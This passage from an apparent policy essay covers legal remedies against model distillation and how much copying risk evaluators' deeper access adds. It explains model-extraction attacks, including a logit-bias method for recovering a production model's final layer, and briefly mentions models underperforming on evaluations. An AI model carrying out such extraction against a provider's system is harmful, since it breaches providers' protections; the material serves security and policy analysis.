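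A provider that won would still have to prove its loss. The copier may have paid the normal price for every token, so the provider would need to show how many customers it lost because copying improved the copier's model. Nobody has measured that effect for Kimi K3 or any other disputed model. Collecting damages from a company whose assets are mostly in China would also be difficult.

### Copyright in the replies

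Copyright protects works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a work whose only listed author was a machine couldn't be registered. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt doesn't usually give a person enough control over the output to be its author.

In the United States, copyright therefore probably doesn't cover most of the text a copier collects. Where it does, because a person wrote or edited part of the text, the provider is unlikely to own the copyright. A copier who was sued could also argue that training on the text is fair use, an exception to copyright that AI companies themselves rely on.

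### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights clearly qualify, but distillation doesn't copy them. It uses the model's replies, and ordinary replies are hard to call secret when any paying customer can obtain them. The Act also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it.

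The Act could help a provider because it counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, which could cover false accounts. A large collection can also be secret even when its parts are not. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a bot had taken more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many might still be misappropriation. The comparison isn't exact, since Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, whereas a language model generates its replies on request.

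The argument is easier to make for hidden reasoning, which providers work hard to keep secret. If someone used a flaw to extract it, as OpenAI alleges people associated with Moonshot did, a court would much more easily find that the reasoning was a secret and that they obtained it improperly.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond what is authorized. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to see the record, whatever his reason. A customer who pays for an account and secretly uses the replies for training seems to be in a similar position.

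Using fraudulent accounts increases the legal risk, particularly after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), another appeals court held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough by itself, but that Power broke the law by continuing after Facebook sent it a letter withdrawing permission and blocked its network addresses. A company that kept opening accounts under false names after a provider told it to stop would be at similar risk. A provider that silently closes thousands of anonymous accounts has a weaker case, because it may not be able to show that the company behind them was told to stop.

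According to SUN MEDIA, a Taiwanese news service, the White House memo of April 2026 treats both this law and the trade-secrets law as inadequate against large-scale extraction.

### The laboratories' own training data

Critics point out that the companies complaining about distillation trained their models on other people's books, articles and websites, often without permission. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, Johnson (2026) calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

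The companies' main answer is that training on these works is fair use because it turns them into something new. American courts have partly agreed. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who also heard X's case, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful because the resulting models could flood the market for the originals.

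Providers can also argue that a distilled model is a direct substitute for its teacher, while a chatbot isn't a substitute for a novel. A Delaware ruling of February 2025 partly supports this distinction. The start-up Ross Intelligence had used the editorial summaries in Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool, and the judge rejected its fair-use defence. But people had written those summaries, so Westlaw's owner had a copyright to enforce, which OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack. Many authors and publishers also say chatbots compete with them.

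The providers' better answer to the criticism that they also trained on other people's work is that copiers used false accounts. Lying about one's identity to get a service is different from reading a public web page. The contrast isn't complete, though, because Anthropic has also been accused of breaching a site's terms. The discussion site Reddit sued it in June 2025 for collecting users' posts, a claim Anthropic disputes. The criticism doesn't give a copier a defence to a claim for breach of contract, but it does make it harder for the companies to call the training itself theft.

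### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

A bill in Congress would avoid most of these obstacles by punishing foreign copiers through sanctions instead of lawsuits. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised querying that extracts a closed model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

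- it gets around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- it uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- it violates terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train other models

Since any one condition is enough, a developer who used their real name and broke only the terms of service would be an attacker. "Entity of concern" includes any foreign person, not just those in China, who carries out such an attack on an American company's model, so a French start-up could qualify but an American company that did the same thing couldn't. On a literal reading, a company that bought saved conversations and never queried the model couldn't qualify either.

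The government could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, coordination, timing, focus on particular abilities, and fit with another model's development schedule. Providers already use most of these signs, and honest customers can show several of them.

The State Department would have to identify the attackers within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It would publish a list of those active in the past year, but couldn't reveal a provider's confidential information without permission. The department could therefore name a company publicly without disclosing the evidence against it. SUN MEDIA reports proposals to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and protect safety research and open-source development.

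The President could freeze the American assets of the companies identified. A committee of government agencies would also have to vote within 210 days on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. In the version introduced in April, this vote covers only attacks made after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would vote on 30 days of new activity, and the vote would not cover the campaigns alleged in 2026.

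The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Lobby's page on the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* gives the vote as 43 to none. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the text to a larger bill through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The model theft bill evidently hadn't become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

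*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills whose provisions lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill, and H.R. 8283 isn't among them. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but the unanimous committee vote suggests that they don't object to the idea.

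A narrower bill from October would direct the standards agency NIST to work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### Sanctions and the Entity List

The administration can already add companies to the Entity List without a new law. In an April report, the House's China committee called on the Commerce Department to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the list, and on the Justice Department to look at possible prosecutions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft.

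The administration has been reluctant to act against DeepSeek even on other grounds. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The case against DeepSeek concerned its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services.

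On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and six other companies in South-East Asia, citing the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba called the decision erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

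According to Tom's Hardware, a company on the US Entity List generally can't buy goods covered by American export rules without a licence, which officials refuse by default. Being listed would hurt a developer that needs Nvidia's chips, but it wouldn't stop anyone from querying Claude through a reseller, which Anthropic already forbids.

### The rule on overseas data centres

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers such chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent company headquartered there. The rule also covers Macau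 and other countries under American arms embargoes.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for 15,832 units, and the threshold is about 758 of these chips. Data centres that operate as a single linked system count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between buildings.

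Operators that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

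This part of the rule does not depend on whether a developer has distilled a model. A Chinese developer that has never queried an American model needs the same permission as one that has copied Claude for a year, and a company that fine-tunes on Claude's replies using chips in China is not covered. The rule could still delay the large training runs that a copier needs in addition to data from the teacher model.

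### China's position

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, but in the Chengdu talks they were reportedly open to acting against intellectual-property theft. How much this would help model providers depends on what counts as theft. American copyright law gives providers little claim to their models' replies, and a Chinese precedent could be worse for them. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image but gave it to the person who wrote the prompts. If courts applied the same reasoning to distillation, any rights in the replies would belong to the copier.

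China's unfair-competition law looks more useful. Since October 2025 it has prohibited companies from using fraud or bypassing technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. The alleged false accounts fit that description fairly well, though a court would have to decide whether replies written on request count as data the provider "holds". An American company that wanted to test the law would also have to show a Chinese court or regulator the account records it has so far kept private.

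## Query access as the baseline for deeper access

Outside researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities often need information that customers don't get, such as token probabilities or the model's full reasoning. Developers hesitate to provide it, partly because it could help someone copy the model. But anyone who can query a model can already copy some of its abilities. The added copying risk of deeper access is therefore only the risk beyond what ordinary queries already carry.

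### What the baseline depends on

Let $Q$ be everything a copier could collect by ordinary querying, and $T$ the material a researcher receives under a higher tier. Let $V$ be the value of some material to the copier, and $\pi$ the probability that the researcher's material reaches the copier. The added risk is then

$$\Delta = \pi\,[\,V(Q \cup T) - V(Q)\,]$$

Suppose querying a model would raise a copier's score on some test by 10 points, and adding material leaked from a researcher with deeper access would raise it by 11. If the chance of a leak is 5%, the researcher's access adds 0.05 points on average. If the copier can't query the model and the leaked material alone would raise the score by 4 points, the researcher's access adds 0.2 points on average, four times as much, even though the researcher has the same material.

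Any paying customer has $Q$ for a model on general sale, so a researcher who uses the same interface under the same limits adds no risk. For an unreleased model, $V(Q)$ is close to zero, and even a researcher who only queries the model creates a new risk.

Developers also keep some versions of a public model unreleased. Charnock and colleagues include two kinds under black-box access: checkpoints saved during training, and "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse requests. A researcher with black-box access to one of these versions may therefore add more copying risk than one with grey-box access to the public version.

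Most testing before release gives testers access only temporarily ahead of the public. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days, though Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If release follows directly after testing, a leak gives the copier a head start of about four weeks at most. That is a small part of a year-long project, but in the dispute over Fable 5 and Kimi K3, the access at issue lasted only about 18 days.

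### Log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can reveal some of a model's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to extract the last layer of commercial models. That layer multiplies an internal vector $g(p)$, which the model computes from the prompt $p$, by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\, g(p)$$

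The result $\mathbf{z}$ contains one logit per token, perhaps 100,000, but $g(p)$ has only $h$ numbers, usually a few thousand. So the logits for different prompts all lie in a space of $h$ dimensions. After more than $h$ random prompts, every new set of logits is a linear combination of earlier ones, and counting the independent sets gives $h$, the model's width. A standard matrix decomposition of the same data gives $\mathbf{W}$ multiplied by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

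No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding a large bias $B$ to token $i$ pushes it into the top five. If $R$ is the token that was likeliest to begin with, and $y_R$ and $y_i$ are the log-probabilities that come back, then

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

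because the softmax subtracts the same amount from both logits. One query covers four tokens this way, and enough queries cover the whole vocabulary.

The table gives the results for five OpenAI models that were available in January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
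| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had given permission, confirmed that all five widths were right. The researchers kept the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models private at OpenAI's request, and they deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't specify the changes, but they had suggested forbidding customers from using the bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities isn't enough by itself, because the researchers' best method could still recover logits using only the bias setting, at 3.7 queries each instead of 0.25.

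The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which the researchers also tested the attack, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does.

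A copier would probably get more from log-probabilities as training data. They carry more information per reply, but that may not be decisive, since Hong and colleagues got better results from a teacher's written feedback than from its probabilities. If the model is on sale, log-probabilities would mainly save the copier some queries. They would matter more to a copier who had only a small, fixed set of replies, such as a leaked file from an audit.

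### Raw reasoning

Full reasoning traces probably add more than log-probabilities do, because they are good training data and most leading providers hide them from customers. If a model already shows its reasoning to everyone, as R1 does, giving researchers the traces adds nothing.

Where providers do hide a model's reasoning, the better they hide it, the more risk a researcher's direct access adds, even if the researcher's permissions stay the same. In OpenAI's internal tests, attackers' best success rates were 54% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a copier who wanted 1,000 traces would have needed about 1,850 attempts against the first and about 111,000 against the second. A researcher who can read the reasoning directly needs 1,000 queries in either case.

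Access schemes differ in where they place raw reasoning. Charnock and colleagues put it under black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only text. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the London think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts raw reasoning at the second, alongside logits. The RUSI placement makes more sense when the concern is copying. Under the first scheme, two contracts for "black-box access" could differ in whether they include raw reasoning, the output that providers work hardest to hide.

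According to Charnock and colleagues, seeing a model's reasoning helps evaluators tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was refusing or underperforming.

### Replies without safeguards, and fine-tuning

A version of the model without refusals adds little to general copying, because a customer can already get answers about mathematics or ordinary programming. It does add training data on the subjects the public model refuses to discuss. In the eight tasks that Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues tested, training on harmless-looking replies gave about two thirds of the gain from openly hazardous data. If that ratio held more widely, unrestricted replies would increase a copier's gain in hazardous subjects by about half.

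The more direct danger is that someone uses the unrestricted model itself, for instance to help with a cyberattack. That is a reason to control access carefully, but it is a separate risk from copying, and a developer who confuses the two may restrict the wrong thing.

Fine-tuning access lets a researcher train the model on new examples while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Some providers have sold this to customers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud, so the baseline for those models already includes part of the risk. Researchers usually want fine-tuning without the provider's filters on the training data. This would let them train away the model's refusals and perhaps train it to write its hidden reasoning into its replies. Unfiltered fine-tuning can therefore give researchers the access described above, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

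### The weights

Someone who can download the weights has a complete copy and doesn't need distillation. This access therefore adds the most risk beyond query access, unless the developer has already published the weights.

Researchers can study a model's internals without downloading it, an arrangement that *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could still help someone reverse-engineer a model, and they cite a 2021 study as evidence that even weights might be recoverable. But Carlini and colleagues describe that study as extracting only a private final layer from a model whose other layers were public. The study doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct a whole frontier model this way.

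A limit on how much data may leave the provider's computers protects weights very well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If a researcher takes away 40,000 replies of 2,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, they total 0.32 gigabytes, or about 0.03% of the model's size. The same limit does much less to stop distillation, because those replies are what a copier wants.

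### An audit of 40,000 queries

Suppose five named researchers spend 20 working days testing a model and send it 40,000 queries. At 2,000 tokens per reply, they collect 80 million tokens. If the model is publicly available at $20 per million output tokens, anyone could buy the same amount of output for about $1,600.

| Collection | Examples or exchanges | Compared with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| *s1* training set | 1,000 | 1/40 |
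| The audit | 40,000 | 1 |
| DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude, February disclosure | over 150,000 | about 4 times |
| Training set for DeepSeek's distilled students | 800,000 | 20 times |
| Alibaba's alleged use of Claude, May to July 2026 | over 151 million | about 3,800 times |

The audit is far smaller than the alleged campaigns, but its size alone doesn't make it safe, because it is 40 times the size of the *s1* set, which was enough to change a student model considerably. If the researchers can see only what customers see, the audit adds almost no risk for a public model. But if they can see the raw reasoning, their files contain 40,000 traces, about two thirds as many as the pool from which Muennighoff and colleagues picked their 1,000.

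Auditors often ask a model the same question many times to measure how reliably it behaves. This repetition wouldn't make their files much less useful for training a copy. The OpenThoughts project found that training on 16 answers to each question worked about as well as training on answers to more questions.

It is less clear who would benefit from a leak. A developer without a reasoning model could learn a lot from the traces, but it could learn much of that from R1 or QwQ, which are free. A developer with a strong reasoning model would gain less from a few thousand more traces on ordinary problems. A leak is more worrying when a strong developer's model lacks an ability that it couldn't acquire from any open model. An audit for dangerous capabilities may collect exactly the examples that developer needs, such as successful attempts to exploit difficult software flaws, recorded with the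 safeguards off. *s1* covered mathematics and science, so its results don't show whether 1,000 such examples would be enough.

### Which conditions keep the risk small

A cap on queries stops anyone from using an auditor's account for a campaign of millions of exchanges. But the cap can't reasonably go below 1,000, as it would have to in order to prevent a collection the size of the one in *s1*, because an audit needs more queries than that. Measuring a failure rate of about 1% with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 9,900 independent queries for a single kind of failure.

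Knowing who the researchers are discourages deliberate leaks and makes leaks easier to trace. In the alleged campaigns, providers had to work out who was behind thousands of false accounts. But identity checks don't help if someone steals a researcher's credentials. Hurel and colleagues give an example from August 2025, when attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft's chatbot and used them to take data belonging to Salesloft's customers from Salesforce. An account that stays open after the audit creates a similar weakness, so Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically.

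Logging lets the provider compare the auditors' queries with the agreed test plan, but it is mostly useful after the fact. At 2,000 queries a day, the auditors collect 1,000 traces in half a day, long before a weekly review. The logs also don't show what anyone does with the saved replies.

Retention rules therefore matter most once an audit includes raw reasoning or unrestricted replies. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to have policies for storing, moving and keeping transcripts, and contracts that require them to destroy the data. They also propose a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging during the evaluation. Such a ban would need careful wording, because an auditor who saves every prompt and reply so that others can check the results has the same file that someone copying the model would make.

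One way to avoid this problem is to keep the full transcripts in what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a clean room, an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information. The auditors could take away scores and a limited number of excerpts, and another team could later check the full record there. An independent body would be a better host than the developer, which has an interest in the result.

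These conditions fail when the auditor also works for a competitor, since people can carry methods and ideas in their heads. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of competitive decisions. The conditions also fail if every approved researcher gets a complete copy of the model. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

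### How access schemes treat ordinary querying

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, start from the access customers already have. Their taxonomy begins with basic sampling and continues through log-probabilities and fine-tuning to inspecting and changing a model's internals. They recommend research APIs that offer the features of existing APIs plus output logits, control over sampling, fine-tuning and stable model versions. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* similarly suggests special logins that give researchers deeper access than commercial users have. Comparing researchers' access with customers' access is close to a marginal comparison, at least for public models.

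These proposals are based on an idea that its supporters call structured access. Bucknall and Trager quote a definition under which the interface should stop users from "modifying or reproducing the system". But even with basic sampling access, a user can reproduce some of what the system does through distillation, so no useful interface fully meets the definition.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and they propose technical, legal and physical safeguards for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues follow them in treating black-box access as the most secure level, and describe the security risks of each deeper level. This approach works well for weights and architecture, but it can hide the risk of copying a model through black-box access, especially because their lowest level may include raw reasoning from an unreleased model.

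Hurel and colleagues rate eight types of access against a list of risks, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. Two of the risks concern copying. "Model theft" means getting a working copy, by distillation or taking the weights, and "capability reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer works to build a similar model. The table leaves out the two types of access that they do not rate for either risk.

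| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | medium | low |
| Reading the model's internals | high | medium |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | medium | not applicable |
| Training data | not applicable | high |
| Evaluation data and results | not applicable | medium |
| Computing infrastructure | medium | low |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with context. Each rating covers the total risk of a type of access, not the risk it adds to existing access. Querying is rated a medium risk for theft whether or not the public can already query the model, and the same rating covers final replies, logits and raw reasoning. A developer deciding whether to show an auditor the raw reasoning of a model already on sale would need separate ratings for querying with and without the reasoning, and would have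 to subtract one from the other to find the added risk.

The baseline makes little difference to the risk in the second column. Customers learn little about a developer's training data and methods by querying its model, so nearly all the risk of sharing that information with an auditor is new. Charnock and colleagues' levels combine deeper model access with more of this information. A developer worried about copying could grant the two separately, for example by letting auditors examine activations without telling them how it built the training data.

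A report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the American research institute RAND, deals mainly with theft of model weights. It identifies 38 ways to attack them and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Salminen and Bruny note in *Picking AI's brain* that the AI-specific attacks include "model extraction & distillation". Including distillation is reasonable if the aim is to protect what the weights can do. But a developer could reach the highest level of security for its weights and still sell the replies that a copier needs.

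In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the framework to techniques and know-how, with 44 types of attack. It notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these insights. Limits on queries or downloads can't prevent such leaks.

### What follows from a high baseline

If ordinary querying already lets competitors copy much of what they want, developers have less reason to refuse evaluators deeper access. This argument is strong for log-probabilities from a model on sale. It is weaker for reasoning that the provider hides effectively, and it doesn't apply to unreleased models, weights or training details. It concerns only copying, so it can't settle whether an evaluator should have an unrestricted model that could help with an attack.

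If text alone is enough to copy a model, that could also support the opposite policy, in which providers restrict querying itself through stricter identity checks, lower limits for new accounts and shorter explanations. Those restrictions would affect every customer, and outside evaluators in particular. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) considers the minimum for an informative audit.

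The choice depends largely on whether the restrictions work. If copiers can switch to another provider or an open model, the restrictions take something away from customers and barely lower the baseline. If restrictions cut copying by 90% to 99%, as Anthropic claims for its own platform, an evaluator's access becomes a more attractive target. The provider then has good reason to move evaluators' work into a controlled environment, but it doesn't have to reduce what they can see there.
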